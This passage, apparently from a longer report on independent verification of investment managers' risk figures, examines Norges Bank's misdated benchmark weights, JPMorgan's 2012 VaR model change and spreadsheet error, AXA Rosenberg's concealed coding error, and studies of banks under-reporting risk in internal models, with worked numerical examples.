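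The calculation has two steps. NBIM gives each country $i$ an adjustment factor $F_i$, which stays fixed for 12 months from 1 December, and then applies it to the market value $MV_i$ of the country's bonds:

$$F_i=\min\left(\frac{\text{GDP weight}_i}{\text{market weight}_i},\;2\right)\qquad\qquad \text{index weight}_i=\frac{MV_i\,F_i}{\sum_j MV_j\,F_j}$$

The first step uses market weights from 1 November, a month before the factors take effect, while the second step uses market values from 1 December.

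In an invented example, countries A, B and C have bonds worth 50, 40 and 10 on 1 November, and GDP weights of 45, 30 and 25 percent. A's factor is 45/50, or 0.9, and B's is 30/40, or 0.75. C's would be 25/10, or 2.5, but the cap reduces it to 2. During November the value of A's bonds rises from 50 to 52 and the others stay the same.

| Country | GDP weight | Index weight using 1 November market weights (correct) | Index weight using 1 December market weights (wrong) |
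|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 48.3% | 47.6% |
| B | 30% | 31.0% | 31.7% |
| C | 25% | 20.7% | 20.7% |

Someone who checked whether the benchmark resembled GDP weights would have preferred the wrong weights to the correct ones. If both steps use the same date, the market values of A and B cancel out, and their weights are in exactly the ratio of their GDPs, 45 to 30. With the correct date, the weights also reflect changes in the bond market during November.

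NBIM made this mistake twice. It used the correct date in 2019 and 2020, but in December 2021 and again in December 2022 it took the market weights from 1 December, according to Norges Bank's *Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2023), the letter in which the bank informed the ministry. The letter does not explain why NBIM changed the date. The Supervisory Council later asked whether the error was mathematical or a misreading of the mandate. (The Council's own report describes the misdated inputs as GDP weights, but the mandate's formula supports the bank's account that they were market weights.)

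The mandate's wording at the time may have contributed to the error. Finansdepartementet required index data that Bloomberg had published "one month before" the annual adjustment of GDP weights. The paragraph gave only the date of the adjustment, 1 December, and not the date of the required data, 1 November. However, NBIM had interpreted the same wording correctly two years in a row.

The mandate now specifies the start of the first trading day in November. The ministry proposed this wording in April 2024 as part of a wider rewrite of the benchmark clause, which it justified by the fact that Bloomberg's documentation was no longer public. It did not mention the error. The rewrite also replaced a reference to Bloomberg's GDP index with a formula that uses figures published by the International Monetary Fund each October:

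$$\text{GDP}_T=\tfrac12\,\text{GDP}_{T-1}+\tfrac13\,\text{GDP}_{T-2}+\tfrac16\,\text{GDP}_{T-3}$$

An outsider can now calculate most of the GDP weights from public data, though the market weights still require Bloomberg's bond data.

### What the error cost

NBIM discovered the error on 9 February 2023, the day after the executive board had approved the 2022 accounts. From 1 December 2021 to 10 February 2023, the benchmark it calculated returned less than the one the mandate prescribed. The Supervisory Council puts the difference at 0.024 percentage points for the bond benchmark and 0.007 points for the whole fund. It estimates the loss at NOK 984 million, which is large for so small a difference because the fund is large, at about NOK 14 trillion as implied by these figures.

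A wrong benchmark can cost the fund money because its government bond holdings follow the benchmark closely. In 2020 the bank told the ministry that it normally trades to remove even accidental currency differences between the portfolio and the benchmark. When NBIM shifted the benchmark towards certain countries, it would therefore have shifted the portfolio the same way. The loss was a matter of luck, since the same mistake would have earned the fund money if bond markets had moved the other way.

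The error also slightly inflated NBIM's reported excess return for 2022, which fell from 0.88 to 0.87 percentage points after the correction. If the portfolio followed the wrong benchmark exactly, the fund and the benchmark both lost 0.007 percentage points of return, so the loss did not reduce the reported excess return. The bank said that the error had not affected performance pay or the rebalancing of the equity share between December 2021 and October 2022, since the rebalancing trades would have had the same size and timing under the correct benchmark.

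NBIM planned to have the correct benchmark in its systems by 1 March 2023. It also committed to recalculating everything affected since December 2021 and sending the ministry new monthly statements of the benchmark's composition. The annual report and the GIPS report also needed corrections. The external auditor found that the error affected one note in the accounts and was not material.

The bank recorded the error as a significant breach of the mandate, one of nine breaches registered in 2023. NBIM registered 173 unwanted incidents that year, with an estimated total financial impact of NOK 1.2 billion. The wrong date accounted for about NOK 1 billion of that.

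### Why the volatility limit gave no warning

Expected relative volatility depends on the differences between the fund's weights and the benchmark's. If a manager copies a wrong benchmark exactly and measures itself against that same benchmark, the differences and the calculated volatility are all zero, no matter how far the wrong benchmark is from the right one. A better risk model would not help, because the mistake is in the weights that go into it.

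The fund's tracking error was also far below the limit. The ministry replaced an earlier maximum of 1.5 percent with an aim of staying at or below 1 percent, according to NBIM's *Nytt mandat for Statens pensjonsfond utland*. It raised the figure to 1.25 percentage points in 2016 and has kept it there since, the pensions magazine IPE reports. An evaluation published by the Norwegian Ministry of Finance (2025) put the fund's tracking error over the latest four years at about 0.47 percent, well under half the limit.

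Even an outsider who measured volatility against the correct benchmark would probably have missed an error of this kind. In the three-country example, the wrong date moves about 0.8 percent of the government part away from A, nearly all of it to B. The government part is 70 percent of the bond benchmark, and bonds are 30 percent of the overall benchmark, so about 0.16 percent of the fund is in the wrong country. Suppose the difference between A's and B's returns has a standard deviation of 10 percent a year. On its own, the misplaced money has an expected relative volatility of

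$$0.0016 \times 0.10 = 0.00016$$

or 0.016 percentage points. The error would have to be more than 75 times larger to reach the limit by itself. Added to other, unrelated deviations of 0.47 points, it would raise the total to about 0.4703.

Comparing the benchmark weights directly is a much more sensitive check. Two parties who apply the mandate's formula to the same data should get the same weights, apart from rounding. A difference of 0.8 points for country A would therefore mean that one had made a mistake or that they read the rule differently. This check needs no covariance matrix, and the country weights mostly need checking once a year.

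The ministry could have recalculated the benchmark itself, because the bank sends it monthly statements of the benchmark's composition. It had received the wrong benchmark for more than a year before NBIM noticed, and nothing in the bank's letter suggests that anyone at the ministry had recalculated it. On 27 February 2023, the day before the letter, the ministry amended the same section of the mandate to keep new countries out of the government part. Finansdepartementet's *Referanseindeksen for obligasjoner i Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2023) announces that change without mentioning the error.

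The mandate's provisions on breaches assume that the benchmark is correct. The current version requires the bank to tell the ministry about material breaches of the limits in §§ 2-1, 2-4 and 2-5, but the bond benchmark is in § 2-2. An error there would fall under a more general duty to report material matters without undue delay.

### Whether it matters that the bank found the error itself

In the bank's defence, NBIM eventually found the mistake through the bank's own controls. The bank wrote to the ministry 19 days later and volunteered a correction that lowered its own reported performance. In the letter, it named some of the affected reports and promised to specify the others later. The Supervisory Council concluded that the board's governance and control in 2023 had been good, and that its own supervision had found nothing meriting particular comment. This is decent evidence that the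 bank does not hide errors once it knows about them.

The episode is weaker evidence that the bank finds its errors. This one went undetected through a year of monthly reports, and NBIM repeated it in a second annual calculation. The Council's count of nine breaches also comes from the bank's own reporting, so it can't include any that the bank missed. An outside recalculation would give some idea of how many the bank missed. Such a check would matter more if the manager had a motive to be wrong, since an error that lowers the benchmark makes the manager's results look better and gives the manager less reason to look for it.

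The Council also complained about how it learned of the error. It first heard of it at its meeting on 22 and 23 February, when it was considering the accounts, and later resolved that the bank should have covered the matter in more detail there. A supervisor that works from the bank's papers depends on the bank to decide what they include. The Council also said it should have received the auditor's assessment of the error's materiality in writing before the meeting, rather than only orally.

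In June 2023 the board assigned Internal Audit to calculate the benchmark independently, and the unit first did so that December, when the country weights change. This check should now reveal a repeat of the old mistake within weeks. The Council asked why the board had given a routine control to the unit that is supposed to review other people's controls. The bank's management and the head of Internal Audit replied that they had considered other options and that the unit was the most suitable because of the size of the risk.

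Internal Audit is independent of NBIM but not of Norges Bank, the manager bound by the mandate. Its recalculation can catch a wrong date or a programming error. It offers less protection if the board prefers a convenient reading of the formula, because Internal Audit reports to the board. The ministry could get a calculation from outside the bank without new powers, because the mandate still entitles it to have the data delivered to a firm that assists it.

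## Manager-owned risk models at JPMorgan and AXA Rosenberg

Unlike the benchmark calculation that Norges Bank got wrong, a risk model has no single right answer, so a firm that owns one has more room to change it or to stay silent about its faults. In January 2012, a unit of the US bank JPMorgan Chase exceeded its VaR limit and within days adopted a new model that roughly halved its reported VaR. AXA Rosenberg, a Californian investment manager, learned in June 2009 that its model contained a programming error and told its clients ten months later.

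### JPMorgan's new VaR model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. It also traded credit derivatives, whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. In the most common kind, the credit default swap, one side pays a regular premium and the other pays compensation if a borrower defaults. Much of the CIO's portfolio was in swaps on indices of a hundred or so companies. The trader who built it, Bruno Iksil, became known as the London Whale because his bets were big enough to move the market.

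The CIO and the bank as a whole had separate VaR limits. According to the March 2013 report of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the CIO exceeded its own limit in January 2012 and caused the bank to exceed the bank-wide limit. The CIO then switched to the new model.

JPMorgan's public figures give an idea of the difference. In its earnings release of 13 April 2012, the bank put the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter at $67 million. It revised this to $129 million in its quarterly report a few weeks later, according to InvestmentNews' *Hardy har VAR*. By then the bank had dropped the new model. When it filed the report on 10 May, it also disclosed a loss of about $2 billion on the credit portfolio since the start of April, according to a 2013 SEC order. The losses eventually passed $6.2 billion as the bank tried to reduce the position over the following months.

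The Senate report says the office broke limits on the portfolio's sensitivity to credit spreads (the yearly cost of insuring a company's debt) as well as the VaR limit. Another of the bank's models, used for capital rules, estimated a possible loss of billions of dollars over a year, but managers in the CIO dismissed the result. JPMorgan therefore had several warnings from its own systems while its headline VaR was falling.

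### How a model change ends a breach

A desk that is over its VaR limit can sell positions, ask for a higher limit or change the model. If the limit is $100 million and the VaR is $130 million, a new model that halves the VaR of any portfolio the desk holds would lower it to $65 million without any sales.

| Response | Reported VaR | VaR under the old model | Size of portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
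| Sell positions | $100 million | $100 million | 23% smaller |
| Raise the limit to $130 million | $130 million | $130 million | Unchanged |
| Adopt the new model | $65 million | $130 million | Unchanged |
| Adopt the new model, then use the whole limit | $100 million | $200 million | 54% larger |

The new model ends the breach and gives the desk room to grow by half. JPMorgan's traders kept enlarging the credit portfolio after the change, according to the Senate report. To raise the limit, someone would have had to approve taking more risk, whereas a model change can pass as a technical improvement.

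An owner can close this gap by adjusting the limit whenever the model changes. If both models run on the same portfolio on the day of the change, the new limit is

$$L_{\text{new}} = L_{\text{old}} \times \frac{\text{VaR}_{\text{new}}}{\text{VaR}_{\text{old}}}$$

In the example, this gives $100 million × 65/130, or $50 million. The desk's new VaR of $65 million is still 30 percent over the limit, as before. The adjustment is accurate only for the portfolio held that day, because two models rarely differ by the same proportion for every position. It also assumes that the owner chose the limit with the old model in mind. If the old model exaggerated risk, the owner may be willing to keep the old limit, but that is an explicit decision to permit a larger portfolio.

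A milder measure would be to require the manager to publish both figures for a time, as Norway's mandate does. Under a similar rule, JPMorgan's April release would have reported roughly $129 million alongside the $67 million.

JPMorgan maintained that it had no duty to disclose the change at that point. In December 2012 Douglas Braunstein, then its chief financial officer, wrote to the SEC that the January model was an "interim change" that the bank had already reversed when it filed its quarterly report in May. He argued that there had therefore been no model change in the legal sense, according to *JPMorgan tells SEC new VaR model didn't require prior disclosure*, a news report reposted by Better Markets. Whatever its merits in securities law, this argument would defeat the purpose of a mandate, because a manager could use a lenient model while over the limit and return to the old one before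 the next formal report, without having to disclose either change.

In early 2013 the bank adopted at least its fourth risk model for the credit portfolio since January 2012, according to Better Markets' repost of *JPMorgan switches risk model again after whale loss*. The bank said the latest change had an insignificant effect on average VaR in the affected businesses. A limit fixed in dollars can permit a different amount of risk after each change of model, though a change isn't suspicious in itself.

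### The spreadsheet errors

A quantitative analyst in London wrote the January model. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* draws on the bank's January 2013 task force report, which says the model ran through a series of Excel spreadsheets and staff had to copy and paste data between them by hand. The bank had also not tested the model properly.

The best-known error was in a formula that turned a series of rates into percentage changes, from which the model estimated volatility. The analyst meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 104, the two results would be

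$$\frac{104-100}{(104+100)/2}=3.9\%\qquad\qquad\frac{104-100}{104+100}=2.0\%$$

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the spreadsheet halved every change it was applied to. According to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013), the bank reported that the error lowered the VaR and was partly to blame for the loss.

It is tempting to conclude that this one formula explains why VaR fell by about half. That would follow if the error had affected every instrument equally, but the portfolio contained bets in opposite directions, and an error in only some of the inputs can have unexpected effects. Take two opposing positions that each have a VaR of $100 million on their own and whose gains and losses have a correlation of 0.9 before allowing for their opposite directions. Together their VaR is

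$$\sqrt{100^2+100^2-2\times0.9\times100\times100}=44.7$$

or about $45 million. If the error halves both volatilities, this falls to $22 million. If it halves only one of them, the VaR rises to $59 million, because one position no longer appears large enough to offset the other. The model also changed in other ways in January, so the share of the fall that the spreadsheet caused can't be worked out from the two published averages.

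### What the reports establish about motive

The analyst reported to a trader who was subject to the VaR limit. On 23 January 2012, while the bank was still reviewing the new model, the trader told him by email to keep up the pressure on the colleagues responsible for approving it. Emails in the Senate report show that managers, who were also subject to the limit, expected the new model to bring the VaR back under it.

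Neither report proves that anyone planted the spreadsheet error, and the bank treated it as a mistake. Work on the CIO's new model had begun in 2011, before the breach, and staff believed, perhaps sincerely, that the existing model overstated the portfolio's risk. A trader who thinks the risk figure used to enforce a limit is too high will push for a lower figure, and will probably look less hard for errors in a model that produces one.

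JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) leans towards bad judgement as the explanation. It calls the Chief Investment Office's judgement, execution and escalation of problems in the first quarter poor, and concedes that scrutiny did not keep up with the portfolio's growing complexity. The task force was a management review, though outside lawyers assisted it and it reported to a board committee. The Senate subcommittee had no stake in the bank and took a harsher view, but it too relied on circumstantial evidence about why the model changed when it did.

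The claim in Better Markets' repost that the new formula "fueled" the loss is also stronger than the evidence supports. The formula removed one of the limits that might have forced the traders to reduce their positions, but it did not determine which positions they took, and they were breaking other limits at the same time.

### What a second calculation would have shown at JPMorgan

Running the old model alongside the new one would have been the quickest check. It needed only the bank's position file and existing software, and it would have shown on the first day that the VaR had halved without any sale. An owner who saw both figures would have known that the breach had ended because the model had changed, though not which figure was more accurate.

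A backtest could have helped decide between the models, but more slowly. The bank calculated VaR at the 95 percent level. If returns follow a bell curve and the model's volatility is half the true figure, losses exceed VaR on about 20 days in 100 instead of 5. After 20 trading days, a supervisor who questions any model with four or more such losses would catch the bad model about 61 percent of the time and wrongly question a good one less than 2 percent of the time. After 60 days, with a threshold of seven losses, the chance of catching the bad model is about 97 percent. At JPMorgan, 60 trading days from late January would have ended in late April, after much of the damage. Backtests also rely on the firm's record of its daily gains and losses, which at the CIO came from prices the traders helped set.

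The April losses make the same point crudely. There were about 27 trading days between the start of April and the bank's announcement on 10 May. A loss of $2 billion over that time averages about $74 million a day, so the average daily loss was larger than the $67 million that the CIO was supposed to exceed only one day in twenty. (The comparison is rough, since the $67 million is an average for the previous quarter and covers the whole CIO.)

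A sceptic could object that nobody outside the bank could have done the calculation, because the instruments were too complicated and the market too thin. The objection is weakest for the index swaps, which dealers quoted every day. For these, an outsider could make a fair estimate of risk from three numbers. A swap on $10 billion of debt with an interest-rate-style sensitivity of 4.5 years gains or loses about

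$$\$10\text{ billion}\times4.5\times0.0001=\$4.5\text{ million}$$

for each basis point (hundredth of a percentage point) by which the credit spread moves. If daily moves have a standard deviation of 3 basis points, the one-day VaR at 95 percent is 1.645 × 3 × $4.5 million, or about $22 million. An outsider who got the sensitivity wrong by 10 percent would get the VaR wrong by 10 percent, which is far too little to hide a halved volatility.

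The CIO also held tranches, which are slices of an index that absorb only part of its losses. The objection has more force for these because their value depends on how likely the companies in the index are to default together, and two competent firms can disagree about that. Outsiders still valued the trades, because every derivative has a counterparty. The Senate report describes counterparties disputing JPMorgan's valuations in the spring of 2012, in some cases because the CIO had recorded more favourable prices than other dealers used, including JPMorgan's own investment bank. An independent measurer with the full list of positions could have collected such quotes and flagged the positions where they were far from the CIO's prices.

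A correct VaR would still have been a poor forecast of the eventual loss. The restated figure of $129 million covers a single day. Multiplying it by the square root of the number of days, the usual way to extend it to a longer period, gives about $1.4 billion over six months, less than a quarter of the loss. VaR models generally assume that the holder can trade at market prices, but a trader whose bets move the market can't sell at the quoted price. A holdings-based cap on positions as a share of the market's usual trading volume would have addressed this problem directly. The cap requires trading volumes from dealers or a clearing house, but no covariance matrix.

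The bank would also have had to act on the second figure. In January its executives temporarily raised the bank-wide VaR limit while they waited for the new model, so they might have raised it again if an outsider had reported a VaR twice as high. JPMorgan set the limits, measured compliance with them and granted exceptions, and an independent party would have taken over only the measurement.

### The coding error at AXA Rosenberg

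AXA Rosenberg is a closer precedent for an automated manager, because its software largely decided what clients' portfolios held. The group consisted of a parent company, an investment adviser that ran the portfolios, and the Barr Rosenberg Research Center, which wrote the code. Co-founder Barr Rosenberg had developed the model himself.

The model estimated which shares would do well and how their prices moved together. An optimiser program then chose the portfolio with the best trade-off between expected return and risk. According to the SEC's order of February 2011, the optimiser received some risk figures as percentages and others as decimals, and from 2007 faulty code failed to convert them to the same unit. The optimiser therefore gave too little weight to common-factor risk, which is the risk that shares share through factors such as industry or country. InvestmentNews' *Barr Rosenberg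 barred from securities biz for life* reports that, according to the SEC, the error disabled a component that managed risk.

An invented example shows how a mistake about units changes a portfolio. A manager considers overweighting one industry by a fraction $x$ of the portfolio. The bet has an expected extra return of $\alpha$ per unit and two independent sources of risk, a common-factor volatility $\sigma_c$ and a volatility specific to the chosen shares $\sigma_s$. With $\lambda$ for the client's aversion to risk, the optimiser maximises

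$$\alpha x-\tfrac12\lambda(\sigma_c^2+\sigma_s^2)x^2$$

which gives

$$x=\frac{\alpha}{\lambda(\sigma_c^2+\sigma_s^2)}$$

Let the extra return be 1 percent, $\lambda$ be 5 and each volatility be 10 percent. The correct overweight is 0.01/(5 × 0.02), or 10 percent of the portfolio. Suppose the common-factor volatility is stored as 0.1, meaning 10 percent, but the program reads it as 0.1 percent. The common-factor variance almost disappears, and the optimiser roughly doubles the overweight.

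| | Correct code | Code with the wrong unit |
|---|---|---|
| Overweight | 10% | 20% |
| Expected relative volatility according to the program | 1.41% | 2.00% |
| Expected relative volatility with the correct units | 1.41% | 2.83% |

If the client's limit were 2.5 percent, the program would report a comfortable margin while the portfolio was over it. At JPMorgan, the new model changed the reported figure and left the positions to the traders. At AXA Rosenberg, the error changed the positions directly, and the software chose them to look efficient by its own faulty estimates. (Even an optimiser without a bug tends to prefer bets whose risk its model happens to underestimate.)

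### Ten months of silence

An employee of the research centre found the error while comparing the model in use with a new version, according to the SEC's order. Others learned of it in stages.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2009 | Rosenberg learns of the error and tells colleagues to keep quiet and not to fix it immediately |
| October 2009 | Rosenberg denies that the model has any significant errors |
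| November 2009 | The group's global chief executive learns of the error |
| March 2010 | Rosenberg tells SEC examiners, after hearing that they are about to inspect the firm |
| April 2010 | The firm tells its clients |
| February 2011 | Three AXA Rosenberg companies settle with the SEC |
| September 2011 | The SEC brings fraud charges against Rosenberg, who is barred from the securities industry for life |

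PLANSPONSOR's *SEC Charges Quant Manager With Fraud* (2011) reports the October denial, and the SEC (2011) reports the instruction to keep quiet. The firm had fixed the code by the time clients heard about the error. Until then, according to the SEC, it had blamed the weak performance on market volatility. Clients had little reason to doubt that explanation so soon after the financial crisis.

The three companies agreed to pay clients the $217 million that the error had cost them, plus a $25 million penalty, according to Financial Planning's *AXA Rosenberg to Pay $242 Million Over 'Coding Error'*. PLANADVISER's *SEC Charges AXA Rosenberg Units with Securities Fraud* reports that they also had to hire an independent consultant with expertise in quantitative investing to review their disclosures and strengthen the role of compliance staff. As reported there, the settlement did not provide for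 an outsider to keep recalculating the portfolios' risk.

The SEC punished the concealment. In its February 2011 order, quoted in NYU's *AXA Rosenberg Group LLC*, the SEC wrote that the firm "concealed from investors a material error in its computer code". Robert Khuzami, then head of enforcement, said that Rosenberg "chose concealment over candor". Motive is clearer here than at JPMorgan because regulators found that Rosenberg gave specific instructions to hide the error, and did so for his own benefit. The evidence concerns his actions after June 2009 and does not suggest that anyone introduced the error deliberately.

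The disclosure to the SEC is hard to credit entirely to the firm's own controls. NYU's database of enforcement cases lists self-reporting among the firm's acts of cooperation, but Rosenberg spoke to the examiners only once he expected them. In March 2012 the SEC also credited a former senior executive of the firm with substantial cooperation in the investigation (SEC, 2012). A client without independent figures had to wait for someone at the manager, or for a regulator, to disclose the problem.

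### Whether an outsider could have caught the error

A client could have measured the portfolio's risk without AXA Rosenberg's code. The holdings were ordinary listed shares, so the client's custodian had a record of them and an index firm could supply the benchmark. Commercial risk models were also available, and Rosenberg himself had founded Barra, one of the first firms to sell them, in the 1970s. Anyone with these three inputs could have estimated the portfolio's risk at the first month-end after the faulty code began to influence trading, roughly two years before the employee found the error.

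The estimate alone would probably not have exposed a bug. In the example, the client would see 2.83 percent where the manager's program gave 2.00 percent, and the manager could reply that two risk models often differ by that much. The history of the two figures would be more informative. Both are 1.41 percent before the error, and afterwards the client's figure is 1.41 times the manager's. If the client's model always gave results 20 percent higher, the ratio would start at 1.2 and still rise by the same proportion. If the ratio changed suddenly soon after a software release, the client could ask specifically about that release. In 2007 and 2008, a change in the ratio would have been harder to interpret, because models adapt to rising volatility at different speeds.

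A breakdown of the risk would have been a better clue than the total. With correct code, common factors account for half the variance in the example. In the faulty program they account for about one part in 10,000, which no experienced analyst would believe of a portfolio with a 20 percent overweight in one industry. But the client would need the figures that the optimiser used. If the manager prepared client reports with a separate program that handled the units correctly, the reports would show the right risk, and only a comparison with the optimiser's figures would reveal the fault.

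Rebuilding the whole model would have been much harder. An outsider would have needed its return forecasts, which were the firm's trade secret, to calculate what clients' portfolios should have held and what the error had cost. But an outsider can check a risk limit without knowing the manager's return forecasts.

An outside tester could have gone further without seeing the code, by giving the manager's program a few artificial portfolios with known risks and comparing its results with the correct ones. For a portfolio with no share-specific risk and a common-factor volatility of 10 percent, the program should report a total volatility of 10 percent, but the faulty program in the example would report 0.1 percent. The test takes minutes, and the owner could require the manager to pass it after every software change, provided that the tested program is the same one that chooses the portfolio.

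## Banks that calculate their own capital requirements

Regulators investigated JPMorgan and AXA Rosenberg because something had already gone wrong, so these cases can't show how often firms understate risks they measure themselves. Bank capital calculations offer better evidence because many banks have used their own models to calculate the same regulatory quantities for years, and researchers can compare the results with later defaults, trading losses and each other.

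A bank must fund part of its assets with its owners' capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Riskier assets require more capital. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international standards, at first gave each broad category of assets a fixed risk weight. In 1996 it let banks use their own VaR models for trading positions, and in 2004 the Basel II agreement let them use their own models for loans too. Plosser and Santos explain in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* that a loan's risk weight now depended on the bank's own estimates of the borrower's probability of default, the share of the loan the bank would lose in a default, and the amount outstanding at the time. A supervisor must approve the model, but the bank builds it, runs it and reports the result.

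Small changes in these estimates can noticeably change the capital a bank needs. Suppose a bank has a €100 million company loan with a maturity of 2.5 years and expects to lose 45 percent of it in a default. If the bank puts the probability of default at 2 percent a year, the Basel II formula requires about €9.2 million of capital. At 1 percent, it requires about €7.4 million, which is about a fifth less.

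### Under-reported risk on loans

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied individual loans in Germany, where banks moved to the model-based approach in stages, so for a time some loans were under the new approach while others were still under the standard rules. In a working-paper version, they report that the banks underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the model-based approach defaulted more often and lost more money than loans under the standard rules, but had significantly lower risk weights. The model-based loans also carried higher interest rates, which suggests that the lenders knew about risk that their regulatory estimates left out.

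The financial crisis alone does not easily explain the under-reporting. It began soon after the new rules and pushed defaults above forecasts based on calmer years, but it also hit borrowers under the standard rules, and their loans performed better. Inexperience with new models could explain large errors, but not why Behn and colleagues found more under-reporting at banks that gained more from it. Some doubt remains because banks did not switch their loans at random, and the two groups may have differed in ways the data do not capture.

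Syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly, allow a closer comparison. Each bank estimates the default probability of the same borrower, so differences between the estimates can't come from differences between borrowers. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk than other members of the same syndicate, especially on large, risky and opaque loans. The 2014 version put the difference at up to 100 basis points across a bank's portfolio, equal to the gap between 2 and 1 percent in the example above.

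Some banks may have more optimistic models than others. Plosser and Santos allowed for this by comparing each bank with itself over time, and the link with capital remained, so permanent differences between banks' models can't explain it. Reverse causation is also unlikely, because lowering its risk estimates raises a bank's reported capital ratio, which would make optimistic banks look well capitalised.

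Honest disagreement still accounts for some of the variation. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared nine large US banks and found that their estimates of default probability differed widely, but only a few banks' estimates were systematically higher or lower than the rest. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, used confidential Federal Reserve data to trace part of the disagreement to differences between credit models. Both results are compatible with those of Plosser and Santos, because banks can disagree for many reasons and still lean towards lower estimates when they are short of capital.

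### Under-reported risk in trading

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, looked for the same bias in trading portfolios by counting exceptions, the days on which a bank's loss exceeds its VaR. Their data cover the US, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. Banks had substantially more exceptions in the quarter after their equity capital fell. The effect was larger at banks with big trading operations and during stress across the financial system. In a 2014 draft, Begley and colleagues reported that a one-standard-deviation fall in equity tripled the number of exceptions.

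A correct VaR at 99 percent should produce exceptions on 1 percent of days. If returns follow a bell curve, a rate of 3 percent means the reported VaR is about 19 percent too low.

This could happen at an honest bank, because trading losses reduce equity, often just as markets become more volatile, and a VaR model that uses past prices takes time to catch up. Begley and colleagues therefore separate the effect of incentives from errors that arise when actual volatility differs from the forecast. They also use a threshold in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly. There is no reason for a slow model to cause a change in exceptions at that threshold, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though separating incentives from forecast errors depends on how well they measure volatility.

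Sizova used a larger hand-collected data set and also found under-reporting. According to her, banks' changes to their models seem only to have made the banks look safer than they were, as JPMorgan's changes did in 2012.

These studies are observational, and none proves that a particular bank cheated. But they use different data and have different weaknesses, and all find that banks report lower risk where they have more to gain from doing so. This suggests that an owner who sets a risk limit in a mandate should trust the manager's own figure least when it is close to that limit. Norway's oil fund has little to gain from a low estimate, because its tracking error is well under half its ceiling.

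### Forty-three banks and the same portfolios

Supervisors can remove differences between portfolios by giving every bank the same portfolio. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that sets technical standards for supervisors, does this regularly. The EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers all 43 EU banks with approved internal models for market risk, across 13 countries.

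The EBA defined 105 instruments and combined them into 168 hypothetical portfolios. The banks entered the positions in their systems on 30 January 2025 and did not change them afterwards. They first reported each instrument's value at 5:30 p.m. on 6 February, so that supervisors could catch banks that had misread the instructions. They then calculated risk, including each portfolio's ten-day VaR at 99 percent.

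The EBA measures disagreement with the interquartile dispersion,

$$\frac{Q_3-Q_1}{Q_3+Q_1}$$

where a quarter of the banks report less than $Q_1$ and a quarter report more than $Q_3$. A dispersion of 14 percent means that $Q_3$ is about 1.33 times $Q_1$. The last column of the table converts each average in this way.

| Measure | Average dispersion | $Q_3$ as a multiple of $Q_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| VaR | 14% | 1.33 |
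| Stressed VaR, based on a past period of market stress | 27% | 1.74 |
| Incremental risk charge, for defaults and downgrades | 43% | 2.51 |
| Approximate capital requirement | 21% | 1.53 |

The banks disagreed about how much they could lose on the instruments, but they mostly agreed on what the instruments were worth. Dispersion in market values was between 1 and 3 percent for every asset class except commodities, where it was 14 percent.

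Regulation permits much of this disagreement. A bank may use more than the minimum one year of price history, give some days more weight than others, or scale up a one-day VaR instead of calculating a ten-day figure directly. Each bank also uses its own stress period. The EBA found that stressed VaRs were closer together among banks that had chosen 2008 and 2009. It also recalculated VaR by a single method from each bank's daily gains and losses. This reduced the dispersion for every asset class except commodities but did not eliminate it, so other choices or errors must also contribute. National supervisors told the EBA that they could explain nearly all the unusual results.

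The exercise measures disagreement between banks, not bias. Nobody knows the correct VaR for these portfolios, so a bank stands out only if it differs from the others. If all 43 banks understated a risk to the same degree, the EBA would see perfect agreement. The banks also know that the positions are a test, and they save no capital by understating the risk of a hypothetical portfolio. Artificial portfolios with known risks, like those that could have exposed AXA Rosenberg's error, can reveal a mistake even if every bank makes it.

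### Counting exceptions over 250 days

A backtest uses the bank's real portfolio and real results. The Basel Committee's version counts exceptions to the one-day VaR at 99 percent over 250 trading days, about a year. A correct model should have 2.5 on average. If exceptions are independent, the probability of five or more is

$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{250}{k}\,0.01^k\,0.99^{250-k}\approx 10.8\%$$

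Under the rules that came with the 1996 reform, the capital charge is VaR times a multiplier, which is 3 if the bank has four exceptions or fewer. The multiplier rises to 3.4 at five exceptions, reaches 3.85 at nine and stops at 4 for ten or more, when supervisors presume that the model is faulty. (Supervisors can add to it for other reasons, and stressed VaR was a later addition to the charge.)

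The next table shows how well the count detects a bank that understates its VaR, assuming returns follow a bell curve. The last column shows the charge as a multiple of the true VaR, calculated by multiplying the understated VaR by the average multiplier.

| VaR too low by | Expected exceptions | Chance of five or more | Chance of ten or more | Average charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5 | 11% | Below 0.1% | 3.05 |
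| 10% | 4.5 | 48% | 2% | 2.94 |
| 20% | 7.8 | 89% | 26% | 2.93 |
| 30% | 12.9 | Above 99% | 84% | 2.77 |
| 50% | 30.6 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 2.00 |

The test almost always catches large errors but misses a 10 percent error about half the time. Because the multiplier is capped at 4, a bank that understates its VaR by half holds about a third less capital even after supervisors catch it. It holds less still while the exceptions accumulate, because its multiplier is lower then. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) describes the choice as a trade-off between lower capital now and higher regulatory penalties later. On these figures, the multiplier alone doesn't remove the incentive to understate VaR. The supervisor must also be willing to make the bank repair the model or stop using it.

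An owner could run the same count on a fund's daily return relative to its benchmark. It would work for listed shares and bonds, but not for buildings valued once a year. The count also ignores the size of each loss, so it can miss a strategy that earns small, steady gains and very occasionally takes a very large loss.

### The profit-and-loss attribution test

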